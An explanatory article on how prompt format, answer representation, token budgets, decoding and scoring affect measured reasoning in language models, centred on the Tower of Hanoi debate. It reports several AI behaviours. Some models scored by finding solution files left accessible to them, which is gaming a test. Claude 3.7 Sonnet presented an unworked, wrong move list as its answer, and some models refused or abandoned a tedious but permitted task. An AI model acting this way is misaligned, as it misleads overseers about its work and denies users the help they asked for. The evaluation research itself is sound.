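# How prompt format and answer representation change measured reasoning performance in large language models

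## What a reasoning score depends on

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Researchers measure how well a model reasons by giving it problems with known answers, in mathematics, logic or planning, and reporting the percentage it gets right. That percentage depends on the test as well as the model. The wording of the question, the required form of the answer, the amount the model can write and the program that marks the answers all affect it.

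The best-known dispute on the subject concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, reported that leading models failed to list all the moves once the stack passed a certain height. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple study had also tested, did well on a taller stack when the prompt asked for a short Lua program that prints the moves. The same model can therefore fail to write out a solution but still write a program that produces it. Whether such a model can "solve" the puzzle depends on what "solve" means, and the puzzle is simple enough that each possible meaning can be defined exactly.

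### The Tower of Hanoi and three ways to write its solution

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas published the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 1883. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg. Each move lifts the top disk off one peg and puts it on another, and no disk may ever rest on one smaller than itself.

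The usual solution is recursive, meaning that it reduces the problem to a smaller copy of itself. To move n disks from the source peg to the target peg:

1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, by this same method.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks from the spare peg to the target peg, again by this method.

If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, steps 1 and 3 take M(n − 1) moves each and step 2 takes one, so M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. Adding one to both sides gives M(n) + 1 = 2(M(n − 1) + 1). M(n) + 1 therefore starts at 2 and doubles with each added disk, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk has to move at least once, and it can move only when all the others are on one other peg. Getting them there takes at least M(n − 1) moves, and so does stacking them on top of the largest disk at the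 end.

For three disks that makes seven moves. The most direct answer representation (the form in which the solution must come) is a move list, which spells out every step in order. In the notation of Shojaee and colleagues, each entry gives the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Disk 1 is the smallest, the pegs are 0, 1 and 2, and the stack goes from peg 0 to peg 2:

```
[1,0,2]  [2,0,1]  [1,2,1]  [3,0,2]  [1,1,0]  [2,1,2]  [1,0,2]
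```

A generating program is a short piece of code that produces the full move list when a computer runs it. In the language Python, the three steps above become:

```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print([n, source, target])
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(3, 0, 2, 1)
```

A rule can also determine the next move. Every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one place along a fixed cycle of pegs, which is 0, 2, 1 if the number of disks is odd and 0, 1, 2 if it is even. Every even-numbered move is the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. An equivalent rule picks the disk from the move number written in binary. The disk's number is the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right. Move 6 is 110 in binary, so disk 2 moves, as in the list above. *A model of errors in transformers*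 (2026) puts this binary rule into its prompts so that a model doesn't have to work out a strategy.

All of these describe the same solution, but they grow at very different rates.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest list | Last line of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | `hanoi(3, 0, 2, 1)` |
| 8 | 255 | `hanoi(8, 0, 2, 1)` |
| 10 | 1,023 | `hanoi(10, 0, 2, 1)` |
| 15 | 32,767 | `hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)` |

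The program changes by a digit or two and the next-move rule stays the same, but a solver using the rule for fifteen disks has to apply it 32,767 times while tracking the position of every disk.

### Finding, stating and executing a method

A tester who sets this puzzle may want to know whether a model can find a method for an unfamiliar problem, state a method correctly, or carry one out to the end without a mistake. People do not always have these abilities together. Many cooks, for example, can follow a recipe they could not have devised. There is no obvious reason to expect models to have all three abilities together either.

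A prompt that asks only for a list of moves tests both whether the model can obtain a method and whether it can apply it without error. A wrong list does not by itself show which of the two failed. Asking for a program tests whether the model can state the method and leaves the execution to a computer. A correct program is weaker evidence than it may seem that the model can find a method, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues think it likely that models saw implementations of it in their training data.

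Execution is the easiest of the three to isolate because the tester can supply everything else. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines the plan as the decision about what to look up and how to combine it, and execution as carrying out those operations. Its test supplies both the plan and the facts. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and asks for each move and the resulting position, so the tester can also distinguish a bad move from a good move followed by an incorrect record of the position.

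*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that a language model may state a procedure correctly without being able to follow it, because it learns to recite procedures from instructional texts and to perform them from worked examples. This hypothesis about training is contested, but it is reason enough to consider the two abilities separately when interpreting a score.

### From question to score

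Even when the tester knows which ability is at issue, the score reaches them through several steps. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write it as a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one inside it:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the set of questions, and P turns them into prompts. I is inference, the step in which the model m produces its text. E extracts an answer from that text and marks it, and A combines the marks into one score. The model is only one of these parts, so changing any of the others can change the score even if the model stays the same. A single question, the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, goes through all of these steps.

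A reasoning score depends partly on the task. If the answer key has an error or a puzzle has no legal solution, a capable model is marked wrong. Undeserved credit is more likely with a famous puzzle, because the model may have seen the answer in training and reproduce it without working anything out.

**Prompt format** is the wording, layout, examples and instructions with which the tester presents the task to the model. Instructions can contradict one another. The prompt in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) asks the model to show all intermediate steps but also says that the output must contain only the final answer between two tags, an ambiguity the paper points out. A model that follows the second instruction leaves out working that might have led it to the right answer. Examples can also reveal the answer. The Apple prompt shows the complete seven-move solution for three disks,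 so a model could get the three-disk item right by copying it. For eight disks, the example shows little more than the notation.

**Hidden working-out.** A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It does a limited amount of computing for each token, so it may be unable to solve a problem with many dependent steps if it has to answer at once. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a prompt to "think step by step" can help, because the model can use the intermediate steps it writes in further computing. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Reasoning models are models trained to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), they keep these thinking tokens separate from the final output, and some providers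 do not show them to the user. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, and a low setting can make a capable model fail. Most tests mark only the final answer, so faulty working-out that happens to produce the right answer earns full credit.

A reasoning score depends partly on the form the answer must take. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 255 moves, so a model that must list them all can know the right method and still fail because of one wrong move. If the test requires a program that solves the puzzle, a model can pass by reproducing one it has memorized. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will be right about one time in four.

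**Token budget.** The tester sets a maximum length for each answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) calls this limit the generation cap and describes it as a setting of the test software, separate from the model. When an answer reaches the limit, the software cuts it off, and the scorer receives an incomplete response. This truncation can look exactly like inability in the final figures. Reasoning models are especially prone to it because their working can use up the whole budget before the answer begins. A truncated answer can also be marked correct by chance if the scorer takes the last number in the text and that number matches the correct answer.

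**Decoding.** At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If the odds between two tokens are 9 to 1 at temperature 1, they become 81 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 3 to 1 at temperature 2. Greedy decoding, which testers also call temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) uses it to avoid random draws. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives guidance from government AI institutes, warns that even greedy output can differ from run to run, partly because providers process many requests together. With sampling, one unlucky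 draw in the middle of a move list can make a model fail an item it would usually get right. Conversely, a test that counts an item as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds makes it easier for a weak model to score.

**The scorer** is the program, model or person that extracts an answer from the output and marks it right or wrong. In the Apple study, a program searched the text for a list of moves in the expected notation, and a simulator then played them one by one. For each move, the simulator checked that both pegs existed, the source peg held a disk, the named disk was on top, and it did not land on a smaller one. At the end it compared the position with the goal. Any legal route to the goal counted, even if it was longer than necessary, but one illegal move failed the whole list. A strict extractor can miss a correct answer in unexpected notation, while a lenient one can find an answer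 where the model gave none. For instance, the parser in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* falls back on the last option letter that stands alone in the text, which in a rambling response may belong to an option the model mentioned only to reject. Some models have also scored without solving anything, by finding solution files that the tester left accessible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes this loophole in its list of common problems.

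The average score also depends on how the tester treats responses that contain no answer the scorer can read. The tester may count them as wrong or leave them out of the total. If a quarter of the responses are unreadable and the model is right on all the others, it scores 75 per cent under the first rule and 100 per cent under the second.

### Capability and performance

Performance is what a model did in one test, and capability is what it can do under suitable conditions. The distinction comes from linguistics and psychology, where capability is usually called competence. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with a student who doesn't know the subject but passes by cheating, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a single success or failure does not establish whether a model has a capability. Testers therefore try to bring out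 what a model can do by adjusting prompts, tools, computing effort or training, a practice known as elicitation.

It is difficult to decide what counts as "suitable conditions". With enough help, almost any system can produce a solution to the Tower of Hanoi, but at some point the solution comes from the help rather than the system's own ability. Millière and Rathkopf call a test demand auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. By their criterion, failures caused by such demands should not count against the model. In their example, a model may give the grammatically correct sentence a higher probability but still do badly when a prompt asks it which of two sentences is better.

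By this criterion, whether writing out the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle is an auxiliary demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the aim is to measure the ability to find or state a method, the move list is an auxiliary demand, and failing to write it out correctly is weak evidence about that ability. But the move list is a direct measure of the ability to carry a known method through many steps without error. A program that generates the moves doesn't measure this ability, because the computer carries out the steps.

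## The case that long step lists expose a limit of reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues treat a long move list as a direct test of reasoning, because to write one correctly a model has to apply the rules consistently, keep track of the position and detect its own mistakes. They report that reasoning models did this well on small puzzles but failed almost completely on slightly larger ones, with most of the token budget unused. The models they tested date from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini from January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February), and much stronger models have since replaced them.

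The study appeared in June 2025, and the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted it later that year. The team revised it in response to criticism, leaving out some puzzle sizes, adding experiments and answering the main objections one by one.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The team chose puzzles because a model's training data may include the questions from a published mathematics test. The team found a hint of this in results on the AIME, an American competition for school students. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, but the models did worse on the 2025 problems, which were newer and so less likely to be in the training data. A tester can also make a puzzle larger one step at a time while keeping the rules the same.

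The tests included three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other across one empty space and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

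| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)^2 − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to the number of blocks | about 30 blocks |

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a closely related model that answers without a long chain of thought. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The team analysed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per response. It kept only responses in the requested format and used simulators to check their moves.

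The Tower of Hanoi prompt contains the instruction "Ensure your final answer includes the complete list of moves". It also requires a complete list for every solution the model considers in its working. These extra lists allowed simulators to check the model's earlier attempts as well as its final answer, but they make the working longer.

### The collapse and the fall in thinking tokens

On the smallest puzzles, the versions without thinking did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models pulled ahead on middle-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed from model to model, both kinds solved almost none. The team gave both versions the same total number of tokens, so the one with shorter answers could try more often, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Both still failed at the largest sizes.

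The drop was steep. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved the five-disk tower almost every time. It was right less than 80 per cent of the time at seven disks and almost never at eight, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

As the puzzles grew larger, the models at first wrote more working. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most responses were far below the token budget. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this decline as evidence of a fundamental limit on how well these models can use extra computation, since larger puzzles should require more working.

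That inference treats the number of thinking tokens as a measure of effort, which *Performative Thinking?* (2025) gives reason to doubt. In its maze experiments, reasoning traces could get longer with difficulty when the mazes resembled the training data, but the correlation vanished on less familiar kinds of maze. If length mostly reflects familiarity, a short trace on a ten-disk tower doesn't show that the model reached a ceiling; the errors in its moves are better evidence that it did.

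The simulators also checked the solutions inside Claude's working. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On middle-sized puzzles, it found the correct solution late, after several failures. With eight or more disks, the working almost never contained a correct solution, so copying errors do not explain the wrong final answers. But a solution in the working was also a full move list, so this result does not show whether the model knew the method.

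### Errors near the start of the list

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* objects that the required lists exceeded the models' output limits, but the lists fit within those limits at the sizes where the collapse began. A move such as `[1, 0, 2],` takes about ten tokens at most, so the list for eight disks needs about 2,550 of the 64,000 available tokens, and the list for ten disks needs about 10,200. A single list for thirteen disks would exceed the limit, at about 82,000 tokens. The revised paper drops all towers above twelve disks, and the collapse remains because it begins at seven or eight. Twelve disks is still doubtful, since a model that wrote the list once in its working and again in its answer would run out of tokens.

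An independent test supports the reply. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncation when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models had to give complete Tower of Hanoi solutions in a single pass. However, a response that the model ended early would not count as truncated.

The position of the first wrong move is stronger evidence. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. Running out of tokens cuts off the end of a list, so it doesn't explain an illegal move near the beginning.

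A constant rate of careless slips doesn't fit these results either. A model that made one error every 40 moves on average would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle less than half the time (0.975^31 ≈ 0.46), but Claude solved it almost every time. The opening moves of a tall tower are no harder than those of a short one, so the models seem to have become less reliable from the start when the task was larger. This calculation is rough because the typical positions describe several models together. Shojaee and colleagues also report that models sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. They take this as a sign that the models did not apply one method at every size, though random slips would sometimes produce the same pattern.

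The failures on River Crossing are the hardest to explain by the length of the answer. With three pairs, the shortest solution has 11 moves, and Claude made its first error by about the fourth move. The revised paper omits puzzles with six or more pairs, which can't be solved with the boat the original test allowed, but the failures at three pairs don't depend on those puzzles.

In one sample of Claude's working, on a puzzle with only two pairs, the model rejects legal positions because it incorrectly tracks who is on which bank. It then accepts an illegal position, in which the first actor is with the second agent while the first agent is across the river, and presents its answer as correct. The River Crossing prompt includes a correct solution for two pairs as its example, so the model could have copied it. One selected sample cannot show how often such mistakes occurred, but the length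 of the solution did not cause these.

Models may fail earlier on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi partly because a solver can load the boat in several ways at each crossing. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move crossing still has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi solution. This comparison assumes that the model searches in both cases. A model that has learned the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can solve it without searching, whereas River Crossing has no equally well-known rule. The early River Crossing failures are therefore better evidence about planning than the Hanoi failures, which are better evidence about execution.

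### Supplying the algorithm

The team added the recursive Hanoi algorithm to the prompt in pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This suggests that the models did not fail because they could not find a method. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, told Marcus that "all it has to do is follow the steps".

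The models may already have learned the famous recursion, in which case the pseudocode added nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and needs fewer moves. Providing the algorithm again made no meaningful difference.

The Checker Jumping result is less decisive than it looks because the puzzle's pseudocode does not determine the next move. A model that follows it correctly still has to search, trying the possible moves in turn and backtracking after a dead end. With four checkers a side, this search can take many more steps than the 24 moves in the solution.

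The Hanoi pseudocode also requires the model to keep track of its place in a nest of unfinished calls. *A model of errors in transformers* avoids this with its binary rule. The model must give the first c moves of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labeled in random order so that a memorized list doesn't help. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as c grew. The failure to execute a supplied method is therefore not specific to Apple's prompt.

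The paper nevertheless rejects Apple's conclusion. It attributes the collapse to the attention mechanism, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Slight errors in attention build up over a long text, and once they pass a threshold the model produces a wrong token. Accuracy then depends on the length c, a noise rate r and a number q that reflects how many wrong tokens are plausible. For q = 2 the formula reduces to:

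accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c^2))

Under this formula, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time at one length is right 33 per cent of the time at twice that length. If each move carried the same independent chance of error, the second figure would be 64 per cent. Accumulating noise can thus produce a steep fall even if the model's grasp of the method doesn't change. Claude's fall between seven and eight disks was steeper, but larger values of q make the curve steeper too, so the shape of the collapse doesn't show whether noise or a limit of reasoning caused it.

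In both Apple's experiment and this one, the models could not reliably carry out a procedure written in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues count this as a failure of reasoning because they take reasoning to include consistent execution and checking. This result does not show that the models failed to understand the method.

### Removing the randomness

Random sampling could also introduce errors into a long list. In *On Illusion of Thinking*, the computational linguist msukhareva quotes a version of this objection, which says that even if each token has a 99.99 per cent chance of being right, an unlucky draw will eventually change a digit. But at ten tokens per move, a model that reliable would write the whole eight-disk list correctly about 77 per cent of the time, so sampling errors don't account for the collapse that begins at that size.

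The team tested the objection by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and the model still collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, its accuracy was 18.2 per cent at eight disks, and it collapsed at nine. The difference between the two settings was much larger in Blocks World. R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero, but with sampling it solved 44.1 per cent of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse until 30 blocks.

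The model also made errors at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain all of its errors. But temperature zero removes only the randomness. Greedy decoding will still choose a wrong move if the model gives it the highest probability, whether the cause is a missing method, noisy attention or an unhelpful prompt.

The evidence that sampling delays the collapse in the Tower of Hanoi is weak. Each number of disks has only one standard puzzle, and greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeating the eight-disk test at temperature zero adds little information. A single sampled attempt would also have failed about four times in five.

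Greedy decoding can also cause failures itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that open reasoning models often repeat the same text endlessly at low temperatures. On AIME problems, 37 per cent of responses from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs looped, as did 76 per cent from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. They explain that when the next useful step is hard to learn, a model may give more probability to an easy one, such as restating a fact, and greedy decoding then picks the easy step repeatedly. Most providers, including DeepSeek for R1, recommend a higher temperature for this reason.

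*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reported that a smaller model of the same R1-trained kind had an average accuracy 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding than with sampling. Neither paper tested the full R1, and larger models tend to loop less. Still, loops could account for some of the gap in Blocks World, and the temperature-zero run is not a neutral control.

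### The argument against allowing code

Many critics asked why the models should not just write a program. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a model may have memorized such a program, so a correct one would be poor evidence that it can understand a problem, explore possible solutions and follow logical steps. They compare the critics to a student who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software can give the answer. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to test the student's understanding. The researchers would value code more for a problem with no known program, because writing one would require reasoning.

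Marcus used almost the same analogy in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (June 2025). He counts the models' success with code as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, because the models were unreliable without it.

The analogy supports forbidding software in the exam, but it doesn't justify how the Apple study marked the answers. A teacher who wants to assess understanding reads the working and gives credit for a sound method with a slip in it, but Apple's main measure doesn't. The first-error analysis is more informative, but it records only where the list went wrong, and a model can slip early even when its method is right.

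Shojaee and colleagues also question whether a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools. The Hanoi results can't confirm this prediction about harder tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the program for this puzzle even though it could not write out the long list of steps.

### Marcus and Kambhampati on training data

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it, and he sees the collapse as an instance of this weakness. River Crossing fits this account well. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, which would explain why a model that could write 31 Hanoi moves failed to write 11 river crossings. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus finds the same pattern in LiveCodeBench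 Pro, a set of hard programming problems designed to exclude questions that models have already seen.

He also points out that testing only small puzzles can mislead, whatever causes the failures on larger ones. Some models succeeded with six disks but collapsed by eight, so a tester who stopped at six would have wrongly concluded that they had mastered the puzzle.

Marcus concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But he argues that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without error, and that a machine with general intelligence should be at least as reliable. That is a reasonable standard of reliability for a machine. But if a person who slips at move 40 can still reason, the same slip does not prove that a model can't. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was unconcerned for a different reason. He cares whether the models have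 useful applications, and they do whether or not they can solve the puzzle.

Mirzadeh told Marcus that the team's case depends on the models' written thoughts, not on a comparison with people. The team concluded from those thoughts that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent".

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, supports the Apple findings but gives a reason to distrust that inference. His group had tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Marcus cites the results in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* as a case of performance collapsing as problems grow. Kambhampati doubts that the written working records how a model reaches its answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), his laboratory replaced a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model's performance on a formal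 reasoning task did not suffer. If he is right, illogical working is weak evidence of an illogical process. His doubt does not weaken the evidence from wrong moves in the final answers, which are failures at the task itself.

Kambhampati thinks a reasoning model usually learns to approximate the steps a puzzle's algorithm would produce, rather than the algorithm itself, and can do so only up to a length that depends on its training. He calls that length the inference horizon, and says that the Apple study exposed it and that newer models have extended it, if unevenly. His claim is weaker than the Apple team's proposal of a fundamental limit, because the horizon moves as training improves. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects even this weaker claim. He told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

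## The case that the required answer format hides ability

Many critics accepted Apple's scores but disputed what they measured. On June 10, 2025, a few days after the study appeared, Lawsen posted a short comment attributing the collapse to the form of the required answer. Its first named author was "C. Opus", the language model Claude Opus 4, which wrote most of the text. According to the comment, long move lists run into the models' output limits, and their outputs mention this before they stop. The comment also argues that the scorer treats a model that is unable to finish the same as one that stops on purpose, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution.

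Lawsen later called the comment a joke, and parts of it are wrong. Two other critics, Lawrence Chan (2025) and Sean Goedecke (2025), made a more careful case after trying some of the tests themselves, Chan in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* and Goedecke in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*. Chan works at METR, which measures what AI models can do.

### How many moves fit in the token budget

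The original version of Lawsen's comment claimed that solutions for more than seven or eight disks could not fit in the token budget, which would put the limit almost exactly where accuracy collapsed. It assumed about five tokens per move and estimated the tokens needed for N disks as

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)^2 + C

where C is a constant. The mistake is the square. It would be right if a model had to write the whole list again at every move, but Apple's prompt asks only for one list per attempted solution.

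The formula doesn't give the limits printed below it. It allows six disks with 64,000 tokens, but the comment reports seven to eight. With o3-mini's 100,000 tokens, it allows seven, but the comment reports eight. A limit of six can't be right, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved many of Apple's seven-disk puzzles with a budget of 64,000 tokens.

The revised version admits the error in an appendix. It counts about ten tokens per move and drops the square, with very different results:

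| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens | Tokens by the original formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 | 335 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 | 5.4 billion |

A budget of 64,000 tokens can therefore hold the move list for up to 12 disks, and 100,000 tokens can hold the list for 13. Apple's original tests went up to 20 disks, and the lists for the tallest towers could not fit, so the scores at those sizes are not evidence of the models' ability. But the list for eight disks takes up only 4 per cent of the smaller budget.

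After this correction, the comment could no longer attribute the collapse at eight disks to a hard limit. The revised version argues instead that models stop early because the list would be long. That claim is about how models behave, so the evidence for it has to come from their outputs rather than from arithmetic.

### Outputs that stop short

The comment's own evidence is one quotation from a model's output, which the Twitter user @scaling01 posted after rerunning the Hanoi test: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen takes this to mean that the model understood the pattern and chose to shorten its answer, but doesn't report how often this happened.

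Chan reproduced the Hanoi experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to complete by hand and gave the correct algorithm. It then produced an incorrect list of moves in the required notation without working it out. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chat app, regularly refused to try.

Goedecke ran some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1. Given a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, the model calculated that the solution has 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", and looked for a shortcut without finding one. With fewer disks, it worked through the moves, but first wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious this would be, even when the prompt told it to work through the sequence.

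These outputs suggest that thinking tokens fall because a model that abandons the step-by-step method has less to write. This is a simpler explanation than the fundamental limit that Shojaee and colleagues inferred. Chan thinks the behavior is a natural result of training, which rewards models for solving mathematics problems and writing correct code but not for executing an algorithm by hand for hundreds of steps. Goedecke concludes that somewhere past eight or nine disks, the test stops measuring whether a model can work through the sequence and starts measuring whether it can find a way to avoid doing so. If that is right, scores at eight and ten disks are not comparable.

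The outputs also weaken Apple's argument from early errors. Those errors rule out truncation, but we would expect them in a list that the model wrote without working it out.

Apple's scoring did not separate these cases. Its format filter probably kept outright refusals out of the results, but a careless list in the right notation and a correct but unfinished one would both fail like any other wrong list. The extraction program that Shojaee and colleagues describe also deleted any text after "#", Python's comment marker, so it would have erased a note there saying that the pattern continues.

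The simulator recorded the type of each failure. Breaking the failures down by type and reading a sample of outputs could have shown how many lists broke a rule and how many just stopped early. Chan says reading transcripts is the standard remedy for this kind of mistake, and suspects the team did not look at its data very carefully.

Neither critic, however, reports such an output at the size where the collapse began. Chan saw Claude give up at nine disks or more, but in Apple's tests Claude's accuracy was already close to zero at eight. Goedecke's example has ten disks. The explanation fits DeepSeek-R1 somewhat better, since with sampling that model still solved some eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Models may also start taking unannounced shortcuts at eight disks, but that would need separate evidence.

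An output that stops early also doesn't show that the model could have finished. The model might have made a mistake on the next move, and its remark about length may not be the reason it stopped. Goedecke accepts that nobody knows whether R1 could complete the thousand moves, and expects that fine-tuning or a better prompt could make a model persist. If a model can finish but will not, it should write the full list correctly once something makes it continue. Until someone runs that test, we can't infer the model's ability from the early stops.

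Chan goes further and calls the behaviour evidence of good judgment. That description fits a model that points out the list's length and offers the algorithm instead, but it fits Claude's responses less well, because Claude went on to present a wrong list as the answer.

### River Crossing and the other short puzzles

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), River Crossing with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but Apple's original test included puzzles with more than five.

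Six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first crossing that leaves agents on both banks can bring over at most three agents, so the far bank then holds at most three pairs. The boat must return either with all the agents from the far bank, which puts every agent back on the near bank, or with one complete pair, which leaves at most two pairs on the far bank and at least four on the near one. In the second case, the boat can then take one pair over, but it has no room for two pairs or for all the remaining agents, so the far bank never holds more than three pairs.

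With five pairs, only three would be on the near bank at that point, and their three agents could cross together. A boat for four can take two pairs over and bring one back, so each round trip moves one more pair across, however many pairs there are.

Lawsen's comment compares Apple's marking to penalizing a program for correctly reporting that a problem has no solution. The comparison would hold for a model that recognized the impossibility, but the comment quotes no output in which a model did so. A reader of Chan's post suggested that Apple's team might have used a larger boat for more than five pairs, because an appendix to the original paper mentioned boats for three only up to that number. Chan replied that the main text gave a capacity of three for all the larger puzzles.

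Shortening long move lists doesn't explain the collapse at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Chan attributes this failure to the search that River Crossing requires, and disputes the Apple team's suggestion that examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web. Solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, under the names "Missionaries and Cannibals" and "Jealous Husbands".

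Chan adds that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used a more common name for it, which he considers part of the best case for Apple's paper. If this holds up, prompt format partly explains the failure at three pairs, since the answer representation stays the same. But it doesn't show hidden planning ability, because a model that needs the familiar name is probably relying on solutions it has seen.

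Checker Jumping is even harder for these critics to explain. The puzzle is solvable, and accuracy collapsed when the solution was 24 moves long, which takes only about 240 tokens to write out. Chan did not have time to examine it or Blocks World, but says he would be surprised if similar problems did not affect them. Goedecke later acknowledged that the best reply from readers was that the essay focused on the Tower of Hanoi, even though models failed at far fewer steps on other puzzles.

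### The Lua program for fifteen disks

To show that the answer format was hiding an ability, Lawsen changed the format. The prompt for solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks included the instruction "Output a Lua function that prints the solution when called". Lua is a programming language. Lawsen's comment reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with each answer taking fewer than 5,000 tokens.

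The comment gives no percentages or number of trials, and a footnote says that the budget was too limited to run enough trials for a strong statistical sample. The comment describes the four as "the same models", but Apple had tested only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Apple used o3-mini, a smaller model than o3.

The comment says this test controls for the faults in Apple's experiment. A controlled comparison would keep the puzzle the same and change only the form of the answer. At fifteen disks, the list needs about 328,000 tokens, five times what Claude was allowed, so no model could have passed that version however well it reasoned. The test therefore compares an impossible task with an easy one, and it can't explain why models failed to write a 2,550-token list for eight disks.

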